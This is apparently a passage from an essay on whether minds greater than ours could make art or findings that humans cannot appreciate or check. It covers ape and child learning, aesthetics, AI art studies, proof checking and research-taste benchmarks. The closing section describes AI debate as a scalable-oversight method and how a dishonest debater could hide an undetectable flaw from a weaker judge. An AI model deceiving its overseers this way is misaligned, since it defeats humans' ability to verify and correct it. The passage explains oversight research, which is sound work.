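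Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same broad set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%. The researchers concluded that humans first pull ahead in learning from other people.

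Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the children had sat near a parent and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes had done neither, which could explain part of the social gap. Results from toddlers also may not hold for adults, since two-year-olds who count about as well as a chimpanzee will soon count far better. But they will improve largely by being taught, which supports the original researchers' view.

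Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested the same idea with a puzzle box that had three stages, each with a better reward than the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of nursery children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed one another what to do, talked about it and shared their rewards. More recently, researchers have found that chimpanzees and even bumblebees can learn a trick from others that they hadn't worked out alone, so the difference is not absolute.

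A modest improvement in learning from others can have an enormous effect. Suppose a group invents ten new skills every generation and also keeps a fraction *p* of the skills it already had. The total settles where losses equal gains, at

10 ÷ (1 − *p*).

A group that keeps half its skills ends up with 20. One that keeps 90% ends up with 100, and one that keeps 99% ends up with 1,000, even though its members are no more inventive. This may also explain why human success came so late. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but there were probably only a few million people when farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. For about 96% of our history, we were a fairly rare primate with good stone tools and showed no visible sign of an intelligence explosion.

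AI Impacts makes a different objection to using this history as a forecast. Evolution selected for prospering physically and socially in the short term, not for physics or engineering, and early humans may not have been much better at prospering in this way than their relatives were. If evolution had selected for what humans excel at, it could perhaps have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like us but somewhat worse at everything. AI developers do select for useful work, so they should come across the somewhat worse versions first.

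This reply is strong but incomplete, because developers don't select only for useful work. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, and OpenAI couldn't foresee which abilities would come with it. Evolution similarly improved one thing and produced others as by-products. Reinforcement learning fits AI Impacts' account better.

AI Impacts also asks whether individual humans are radically superior to apes, or whether the advantage belongs mainly to groups that can share inventions. The evidence from toddlers and puzzle boxes suggests that the advantage at least began with groups. That makes the rise of humans weak evidence that slightly better brains produce vastly better thinkers. Humans still had a huge effect on the planet, and it happened very quickly by evolutionary standards.

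### What carries over to minds above ours

The ape-to-human step happened once, so nobody can infer from it how often such steps occur or whether another is possible. AI Impacts points out that evolution also reached the human level without going straight on to something far superior. The usual explanation is that brains need a lot of energy, since ours uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. An AI company can buy more computers, so we can infer little about machines from evolution's pause at our level.

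If culture and language made most of the difference, a superintelligence might not be separated from us in the way that we are from chimpanzees. Humans already have language, so we can learn at least some of what another mind has learned. This agrees with Deutsch's view that humans have passed the only threshold that matters, but it doesn't prove it. There might be a further threshold that we can't recognize, just as chimpanzees, which communicate with gestures, may be unable to recognize what language makes possible.

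Engineers can copy a trained model exactly, which gives machines one advantage that resembles the arrival of language. In the formula above, *p* becomes 1 and the total has no upper limit. A society of such machines could get further and further ahead of us even if no single machine was a much better thinker than a gifted person. Bostrom would call that a collective superintelligence. Each of its ideas might be perfectly teachable, but there could be far too many for anyone to learn them all.

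A creature that can wonder what it is missing can close a gap in its senses more easily than a gap in its intelligence. In 1984 the biologist Katy Payne spent several days beside the elephants at a zoo in Portland, Oregon. She kept noticing a faint throbbing in the air, though she heard nothing. Later she remembered feeling the same thing as a girl, when she sang in a choir near the largest pipes of a church organ. She guessed that the elephants were calling to each other in notes too low for people to hear, and went back with recording equipment. When she and her colleagues played the tapes at higher speed, they could hear the calls.

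Payne had been in almost the same position as the slug, near sounds that she couldn't hear but that meant something to others. A slug that felt the piano through the floor could not have guessed that there was a concerto. But Payne was lucky that the calls caused a sensation she could notice, and that she already knew what an organ was.

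## Whether there could be music or art only a greater mind can appreciate

Suppose a superintelligence composed a piece that sounded like radio static to every human, and told us it was the greatest music ever written. It might be a work of genius or gibberish, and listening again wouldn't help us tell which.

People could at least look for a pattern in such music. They could give the first half of a piece to machines that had never encountered it and have them predict the second half. If the piece used only two notes, a machine that guessed at random would get about half of them right. A machine that got a hundred right in a row would have found a pattern. Compression also tests for patterns, because a program can shrink a recording and restore it exactly only by using some regularity in it.

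Researchers have already found patterns in pictures that humans can't see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that an image-recognition program would, for example, mistake a dog for a cat, although people still saw a dog. They labelled such pictures "cat" and trained a new program only on pictures mislabelled in this way. The new program recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the changes evidently carried real information about cats.

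Failing to find a pattern proves much less than finding one. A well-encrypted message looks like static to anyone without the key. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) gives the example of the digits of pi in *Driven by Compression Progress*. A program that looks only at the last few digits can't predict the next one better than chance, yet a short program can compute them all. Since there is no general way to find the shortest program for any given data, people might never be able to rule out a hidden order in the static.

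Finding an order in the static wouldn't show that it was worth hearing, either. People can easily make patterns that nobody can follow, such as an encrypted telephone directory. A machine with the key could find the structure at once, but the directory still wouldn't be worth hearing. Whether the static could be great music depends on what makes any music great.

### Whose response counts

One answer is that music is great because of the response it produces in suitable listeners. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, held that beauty belongs to our feelings and not to objects, but that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce those feelings. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

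A superintelligence could meet several of these requirements better than any human critic. It might hear finer differences than we do and compare every piece ever recorded. Hume also says people can't perceive the beauties of a great work if their thought is "not capacious enough to comprehend all those parts". He was writing about people with limited minds, but his remark would also apply to a concerto with too many parts for any human to comprehend.

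Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other complains of a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. We could similarly test a superintelligence's hearing by hiding tiny changes in a recording. But the key proved only that the two men had tasted something real, not that leather makes wine worse. Likewise, compressing the static wouldn't prove that its pattern makes it good.

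Hume also explains how to win over a critic who misses a quality in a work. You find simple examples of that quality that he already enjoys, then show him that the work he dismissed has it too. A superintelligence could try this with us. If it wrote short pieces, each displaying one new quality, and people loved them, we would have some reason to trust its opinion of a longer piece that combined those qualities. The method would fail if none of the short pieces moved anyone.

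Hume's standard may not apply beyond humans. He bases it on "the original structure of the internal fabric", which he takes to be nearly the same in everyone. He also says no standard can settle differences that are "blameless on both sides", such as preferring the love poet Ovid at twenty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. A superintelligence's taste for static might be a difference of this kind. The piece could then be great music for minds built like its composer's, and humans wouldn't be wrong to dislike it.

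John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* offers a test that could apply across such a divide. One pleasure is of higher quality than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, even when it brings more discontent. A fool or a pig may disagree, but "they only know their own side of the question". If a superintelligence enjoyed both Mozart and the static, and preferred the static, it would seem to be a competent judge, while we, like the fool, would know only one side.

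However, Mill requires the judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. A machine that could analyse every bar of Mozart but enjoyed none of it wouldn't qualify, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine enjoys anything. Even a mind that had once enjoyed Mozart might have lost the ability. Mill thought people could lose their capacity for higher pleasures through lack of use, and the same may happen with simpler ones. Most adults can't enjoy peekaboo as a baby does, so they are probably not competent judges of it.

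A person whose abilities grew in stages would be a better witness, because they could report on each step. In Bostrom's story about the 170-year-old, the changes begin modestly, and the listener notices new layers of structure in familiar music. Bostrom argues that people who have more of a capacity are generally better judges of its value, and that musically gifted people seem at least as eager as others to become more musical. He admits that this is partly anecdotal, and that the gifted may have been unusually eager before they became good.

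Crisp (1997), in *Haydn and the Oyster*, puts the question as a choice between two whole lives. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating in a warm bath while very drunk. To persuade you to choose the oyster's life, the angel offers to make it as long as you like.

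If only the amount of pleasure matters, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought, a long enough life as the oyster must be better than Haydn's. If one year as Haydn contains as much pleasure as 10,000 years as the oyster, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than 770,000 years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, many people say they would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's was, although some accept that the oyster's would be better at some length. Mill can explain the choice of Haydn's life by saying that its pleasures are higher in quality.

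A superintelligence might think about us in the same way, and refuse to give up an hour of its own music for any number of human lifetimes spent with Mozart. But people who choose Haydn's life over the oyster's have never been oysters, so they don't strictly meet Mill's requirement that a judge has experienced both pleasures. They guess what the oyster feels by imagining being drunk in a bath. A superintelligence that had learned from human writing would know far more about our pleasures than we know about an oyster's, but it might know them only second-hand.

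### Value without listeners, and value between people

The value could instead be in the work itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world that contains only a stunning painting by Vermeer, and assumes for the sake of argument that the painting has aesthetic value there. If a painting can be good with no viewers, music can be good even if no human appreciates it. This view gives the slug analogy its strongest support.

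But it doesn't help anyone tell which static is valuable. The philosopher Mark Sprevak (2006) considered the reverse case, in which aliens don't rate our art as we do. He suggested that someone who believes artistic value is objective could say that the aliens are mistaken, or that they would appreciate our art if they truly understood it. A superintelligence could say either about us.

The claim about understanding is hard to test. A musician might study the static for twenty years, learn to predict every note and still find it ugly. The superintelligence could always reply that the musician hadn't truly understood it. Deutsch's explanation of why some people fail to learn quantum computing is hard to test for the same reason.

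Art may instead be a way for people to communicate. In the 1890s the novelist Leo Tolstoy defined it as deliberately passing on feelings one has lived through, so that others share them. He stuck to this definition even when it led him to reject Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, which he thought ordinary people couldn't follow. By this standard, static that no human can hear as music is no greater than a concerto. It may not be art for us, though it could still be art among superintelligences.

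Even if art beyond human understanding is possible, superintelligences might never make it. In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Chakrabarti questions whether they would need to communicate through art. A lone superintelligence might have nobody to address. Several might let one another inspect their source code, and then they would have little use for a medium that people enjoy partly because it is ambiguous. But Chakrabarti thinks a superintelligence could have other reasons to create. It might want to remember the civilisation that built it, prepare something for aliens it expected to meet, or have some equivalent of pleasure.

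Many people value a work partly for who made it. *Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that valuing human work above AI work that looks just as good is human-centred but not misguided. It opens with a quotation from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*: "We have no need of other worlds. We need mirrors." Someone who wants art to be a mirror would get nothing from the static, however intricate.

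People also enjoy sunsets and seashells, which nobody made, so communication can't be the only source of beauty. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that aesthetic value is one area where people shouldn't want AI to be fully aligned with human values. An artist who never departs from an audience's taste can hardly widen it. But if a machine departed far enough from our taste, its work would seem like static to us.

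### Interest as progress in compression

Schmidhuber's theory explains how the same sounds could bore one mind and absorb another. He supposes that an observer stores what it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Among comparable patterns, the one with the shortest description is the most beautiful to that observer. A pattern is interesting only while its description is still getting shorter:

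I ∼ ∂B/∂t

Here B is how beautiful something is to a particular observer, and I, its interest, is how fast B is rising. The invented figures below show how many bits (yes-or-no choices) a listener might need to store a piece after each hearing:

| Piece | Listener | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One held note | Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pure static | Anyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
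| Mozart concerto | Human | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 590 |
| Mozart concerto | Greater mind | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Greater mind's piece | Human | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Greater mind's piece | Greater mind | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 250 |

Both the held note and the static are boring, because listeners have nothing left to learn from the note and can't learn anything from the static. The concerto saves a human 300 bits on the second hearing but only 10 on the fourth, when it is becoming too familiar. The greater mind's piece is exactly like static to a human. The greater mind learns everything it can from the concerto on the first hearing, so it gains nothing by playing it again.

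A difference in memory alone can have this effect. Take a tune made of low (L) and high (H) notes that repeats these sixteen forever:

L L L L H L L H H L H L H H H H

Suppose one listener remembers only the last three notes. In each cycle of the tune, every three-note pattern is followed once by a low note and once by a high one. For example, L L H is followed by L the first time and by H the second. However long the tune goes on, this listener will guess the next note correctly only half the time, the same as with coin tosses.

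Another listener remembers four notes. Each run of four occurs just once in the cycle, so the same note always follows it. After learning what follows each run, this listener can predict every note. The listener with the shorter memory needs 1,600 bits to record 1,600 notes. The other needs about 20, one for each of the first four notes and one for the note that follows each of the sixteen possible runs.

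A human would soon recognise this tune as a dull loop, but mathematicians can make a similar one for a memory of any length. One that a listener who remembers 19 notes can't follow takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 notes to repeat, or about three days at four notes a second. Some of these tunes follow a short rule that a person could use to work out each note with a pencil. That person could then understand the tune without ever being able to hear its order.

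A mind with a long enough memory could hear the order in the three-day tune, but it wouldn't necessarily enjoy the music. Once it had learned the rule, it would find the tune as dull as a metronome. Great music would have to keep giving a listener new things to learn, or offer something besides learning.

Some evidence suggests that prediction affects musical pleasure. In 2019 Vincent Cheung and colleagues removed the melodies and words from American hit songs and asked people to rate the remaining chords. Listeners liked a surprising chord most when they had felt sure what was coming, and an unsurprising chord most when they had felt unsure. This fits the idea that listeners enjoy having their predictions tested, but it doesn't show that they are rewarded for compressing the music.

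The theory is also more convincing about what can hold a mind's attention than about what makes art valuable. Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out the pleasure of a song that reminds somebody of their first kiss. People also play a favourite record for the hundredth time, when they can have little left to learn from it. He could call the record beautiful but no longer interesting, though that wouldn't explain why they keep choosing it over something new.

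### What human listeners already miss

People already write music that many listeners can't follow. In the 1920s the composer Arnold Schoenberg began building pieces from a fixed order, or row, of all twelve notes in the Western scale. The composer can use the row forwards, backwards, upside down, or backwards and upside down, starting from any note, which gives up to 48 versions. Schmidhuber says people who have learned the aims and rules of this music tend to appreciate Schoenberg more. That suggests training can help people hear music in what once sounded like noise, although people who already like Schoenberg are also more likely to study him.

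A stranger case is Pierre Boulez's *Le Marteau sans maître*, first performed in 1955. The music theorist Fred Lerdahl pointed out in 1988 that it was widely hailed as a masterpiece of this tradition even though nobody could work out, much less hear, how Boulez had organised the notes. The scholar Lev Koblyakov didn't explain the system until 1977, so for more than twenty years the piece's admirers must have been enjoying something else. Lerdahl concluded that composers should use structures that listeners can hear.

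Even among humans, some of what seems naturally beautiful may be learned. In 2016 Josh McDermott and colleagues reported that the Tsimane', a people in the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music, found dissonant chords as pleasant as consonant ones. But people can sometimes tell what a song from another culture is for. Samuel Mehr and colleagues (2018) played short clips of songs from 86 mostly small societies to internet users in 60 countries, and the listeners recognised dance songs and lullabies better than chance.

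People from other cultures can probably understand those songs partly because people everywhere move to a beat and soothe babies. A superintelligence would have neither a human body nor infants, so its own music might lack even these clues. If it learned music from human recordings, it would at least know about those clues.

Memory limits trained musicians too. Symphonies traditionally end in the key they started in. In 1987 Nicholas Cook played music students pieces that did this and versions altered to end in a different key. The change made a difference to them only in pieces up to about a minute long. A mind with a longer memory might hear a symphony return to its opening key after half an hour as clearly as we hear a nursery rhyme do so.

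People also can't follow many melodies at once. In 1989, David Huron asked expert musicians how many voices they could hear in organ music, and they became much less accurate when there were four instead of three. Yet Thomas Tallis wrote *Spem in alium*, probably around 1570, for forty voices, and it is one of the best-loved pieces of its period. Nobody can follow all forty lines, but audiences enjoy the sound they make together.

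Music beyond us might sound more like *Spem in alium*, Thomas Tallis's forty-part motet, than like static. Listeners could love it without knowing how much they were missing. The goldfish that could tell Bach from Stravinsky but preferred neither got less from music than such listeners would. We would have a better chance of enjoying the music if the composer wanted to please humans as well as minds like its own.

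### How people judge art made by AI

Experiments with AI art have mostly tested whether people can tell it from human work and which they prefer. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) used GPT-3.5, already an old model, to imitate ten poets, including Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. Their 1,634 participants, mostly not experts in poetry, correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on most qualities, but gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them.

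Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, those readers failed to recognise great poetry that humans had written for other humans. Readers would presumably find it even harder to recognise a great poem that no human could follow.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found a similar result with pictures the same year. He asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. Even people who said they hated AI art slightly preferred the AI pictures when they didn't know which were which.

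In a 2025 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared short passages by trained writers with passages by AI, all in the styles of well-known authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers were more divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI's passages for both style and quality. As Hume would expect, the experts had noticed faults that other readers missed, but further training could correct those faults.

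The streaming service Deezer announced in November 2025 that 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey had failed to identify which of three tracks were made by AI. This sounds worse than it is, because they had to be right about all three, and someone who is right about each track 70% of the time would pass only about 34% of the time. In another 2025 study, by Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues, listeners did little better than chance at telling AI songs from human ones when the songs were paired at random, but were right about two-thirds of the time when the two songs were similar.

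All these experiments test how well AI imitates human art, not whether it can make art beyond ours, and they would be a poor way to find that out. If readers can't tell an AI's poem from one by Dickinson, that shows the AI can write like her. If an AI wrote something so far beyond her that it made no sense to anyone, readers would probably recognize it as a machine's work and rate it poorly.

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that within a year a model would write a poem as good as the median Pablo Neruda poem. He expected AI poetry to reach 8.8 on a scale of 1 to 10 within a few years but was unsure that it would ever reach 10. Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care."

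Altman meant that people care about the person behind a great work. The best chess players know computers are far better than they are, but they still care about beating the human across the board, and a match between two computers soon gets boring. Cowen promised he would care about a great poem written by a machine. If both are right about themselves, the same poem could be worth a 10 to Cowen and much less to a reader who wants to hear from another person.

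They also disagreed about how a model would get there. Cowen worried that developers grade poems with rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain, and that the best poems may have something no rubric captures. Altman suggested that people who can't write a 10 might still recognise one, and that this might be enough to train a model. Cowen answered that perhaps only humanity as a whole decides what counts as a 10, through a slow and slightly mysterious process. Altman thought even that process could provide some sort of signal.

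Altman's answer is reasonable for poems that people can recognise as great, though the feedback may be slow to arrive. It works less well for poems whose greatness people can't recognise, because the scale measures human responses. If a model wrote a poem that deserved an 11, the judges might fail to understand it and give it a 3, and training on their scores would make the model less likely to write another like it.

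## Whether people can judge work they could not have produced

A poem that deserves an 11 poses a problem because only people's responses could show that it deserves one. In mathematics, by contrast, people can often confirm a result they could never have found. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole walked to a blackboard at a meeting in 1903 and, without a word, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Then he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Cole later said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anybody in the room could have checked them in a few minutes with school arithmetic.

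### Why checking can be easier than finding

The gap between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. To check the answer by hand, you would multiply the two 125-digit factors. That takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications (125 × 125), or about 22 hours at five seconds each, plus time for the additions. Nobody has proved that finding factors must be this hard, and someone may discover a much faster method, but checking them will stay easy.

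Checking that something doesn't exist is often harder than checking that it does. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. If three do, those numbers are the proof. If none do, there is no proof that simple, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, mention an earlier discovery that somebody who knows the answer is no can write a proof that takes only about *n*^1.5 steps to check. For a million numbers, that is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion.

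Claims that something is the best possible can be even harder to check. A head teacher can easily check that a timetable has no clashes, but might have to compare it with an enormous number of others to confirm that none is better.

Checking works best in games and formal proofs, which have fixed rules. It works less well in experiments, which take time and measure only some of the effects. It works worst in strategy, research taste and ethics, where people may disagree about what counts as a check.

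### Trusting a proof that nobody has followed

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a huge amount of computer calculation. After about four years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step.

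Lean is a proof checker that many mathematicians now use. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so the length of the proof and the honesty of its author don't matter. Experts can read the kernel's code and check the proof with a second kernel that somebody else wrote.

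People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. In Lean, 1 ÷ 0 equals 0 by convention, and so does 2 − 3 if the numbers are of a type that can't be negative. These conventions are harmless to anyone who knows them, but a careless author could use them by accident and prove something much easier than the intended theorem. This risk is manageable for a famous problem whose statement fits on a page, but it is bigger for a claim such as "this software is secure", because the formal statement may leave out the attack that matters.

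Games also have a clear standard, but winning confirms only that a player is good, not that every move was. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, people could see who had won without understanding its strategy, but they needed some understanding, or another strong program, to judge a particular move.

### Experiments and calculations

An experiment can show that something works without showing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. If a machine invented a drug that no human understood, people could still test it on patients. But a two-year trial can't reveal a side effect that takes ten years to appear. People would also need a way to decide which drugs to test if the machine invented a thousand a week.

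Calculations in physics are quicker to check, although the people checking them can also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts, each with an answer that is easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day without AI. At first the researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and all the model's disputed answers turned out to be right. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

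This is reassuring, because people recognised that a machine was right and they were wrong. But it also shows how grading gets harder as machines improve. Suppose experts make mistakes on 5 problems in 100 and a model on 2 different ones. The model's answers will then differ from the experts' on 7 problems. If nobody rechecks the experts' solutions, all 7 will be recorded as the model's errors, although 5 are the experts' own. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem. Experts who regraded leading physics tests found that the evaluations were broken.

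A correct final number is also weaker evidence than a correct proof. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid. A model may have used a formula that works for the case in the question but fails elsewhere. That may not matter to someone who only wants the number, but anyone building on the method has to read the derivation.

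### Whether understanding follows

Some correct answers may have no explanation that anybody could learn. To build a chess endgame database, a program starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and works backwards until it has the result of every position. The largest complete databases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, of which there are more than 400 trillion, and some of the wins take over 500 moves. A beginner can confirm the checkmate at the end. But after playing through a win of more than 200 moves, the chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than somebody who had learned chess the day before.

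That is poor evidence for a kind of understanding beyond ours, because the program found the moves by exhaustive search. A superintelligence might find no shorter explanation of them either. The grandmaster John Nunn also learned enough from the databases to write books of practical advice on endgames, though his rules don't cover everything.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the problem is general. Suppose a bank's AI uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, while one that lists all hundred with their exact weights is accurate but nearly useless. The paper supports this with a theorem that no compression method can shorten every possible message without losing information. For example, there are 1,024 strings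 of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, so at least one ten-digit string can't have a shorter code of its own.

The theorem shows that some messages can't be shortened, but not that these include the ones people care about. People also rarely need a completely accurate explanation. The applicant may only want to know whether a larger deposit would have changed the decision, and can test the answer by applying again.

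Go players seem to have learned a good deal from machines. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee looked like a mistake to some commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves were more often good.

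Some of the improvement may be memorisation. A player who copied the openings that machines play most often would score well when judged by a machine, even without understanding them. Machine judges also make mistakes. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it learned to encircle groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the trick and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help. With the help of another machine, people could therefore find and understand a serious error by a far better player.

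Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people ideas from inside the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept only those that were unusual by the standards of human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on these ideas. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, and all four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

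The experiment had four players and a dozen or so puzzles in each round, so practice or luck could explain some of that. It still suggests that a superhuman player has some ideas that experts lack but can learn from examples, without an explanation in words. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are like this, because the researchers had already discarded those that the weaker program failed to learn.

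Alman and Vassilevska Williams provide the best example of understanding in research. They write about 3SUM and the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could substantially beat the textbook methods for either problem. An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some ideas in cryptography. Claude instead found an algorithm that beats both methods, in a session with no human input. Anthropic showed the result to the two researchers in September 2026.

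The main idea is fairly easy to describe. Multiplying two tables of numbers produces a third table, and the fast methods for doing this normally compute every entry. Claude's algorithm starts with one of these methods, from 1982, and skips any step that contributes only to entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other methods and failed. They simplified Claude's algorithm, strengthened it, and used it to solve further problems. They left out some slightly faster versions because those were much more complicated. Claude checked the main results in Lean only after the two researchers had finished writing the paper, so they had both their own understanding of the proof and a machine's verification of it.

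The algorithm has no practical use yet. It cuts the number of steps for 3SUM from about *n*² to about *n*^1.9992, which saves roughly 1% for a million numbers, but its enormous fixed overhead outweighs that saving. Its value lies in what people learned from it about the problem. A correct proof that nobody understood would be worth much less in mathematics of this sort, whereas people would probably accept a cancer drug that worked even if nobody understood why.

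### Strategy, research taste and ethics

Suppose a machine advises two countries to sign a treaty, and they then stay at peace for twenty years. Nobody can replay those years without the treaty to see whether it made the difference. Reed's objection that machines lack feedback on presidential elections also applies to the people judging the machines. They could examine the machine's record on smaller decisions, but good advice on trade disputes may not mean good advice on nuclear war.

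Research taste is slightly easier to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten people who work in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

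To get a more reliable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that somebody felt strongly confident about after discussion and had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the key on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

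Some of the models' mistakes look like plain bad judgment. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been instructed not to.

But the test's answer key consists of the experts' opinions, so it would also mark down a better model whenever that model was right and the experts were wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, the experts could redo the calculation and discover their mistake, but no similar check can settle which of two research proposals is better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026, so a brilliant idea that no human had would count as a miss. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published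 ideas.

Models look far better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts machine-learning problems to solve by designing experiments, which a separate program ran. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time (2.3 times the efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on *TASTE*. Models may have good taste only where they get quick feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately provided. Or expert opinion may be so noisy that it hides some of the models' ability. The order effects suggest that the models' weakness is at least partly real.

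*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined whether models know which of their own ideas are best. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and a separate program attempted them all, including those ranked last. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. But Kanke couldn't show that choosing a model's top-ranked experiment was better than choosing the first one it wrote down. Attempting every experiment can reveal a good idea that the model undervalued, as long as somebody has the resources to do so and trusts the auditors.

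Ethics has no experiment that could do this. People can check a moral argument for factual mistakes and contradictions, but they may reject a good argument because its conclusion seems outrageous. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. He never dared to publish it, and it first appeared in full in 1978. A panel of English judges in his day would probably have scored it very low. If a machine produced a new moral argument today, experts might make the same mistake. They might equally be right to reject it, and the machine's superior record in mathematics wouldn't settle the matter.

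### Debate between machines

Other machines could help people judge. The UK's AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour we want from AI when people can't judge that behaviour efficiently. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

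The method works very well for a long calculation. Suppose two machines disagree about the result of the 2 trillion operations that produce one word-piece, which would take a person 63,000 years by hand. The judge asks both what they had at the halfway point. If they agree there, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they disagree, there must already be one in the first. The judge then does the same with that half, and after 41 rounds only one multiplication or addition is left, which anyone can check with a pencil. The judge then knows which machine made a mistake, without understanding the model any better.

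Most arguments don't divide up so neatly. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, so the honest debater can say only that there must be one somewhere. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory. It assumes that tiny changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet that condition.

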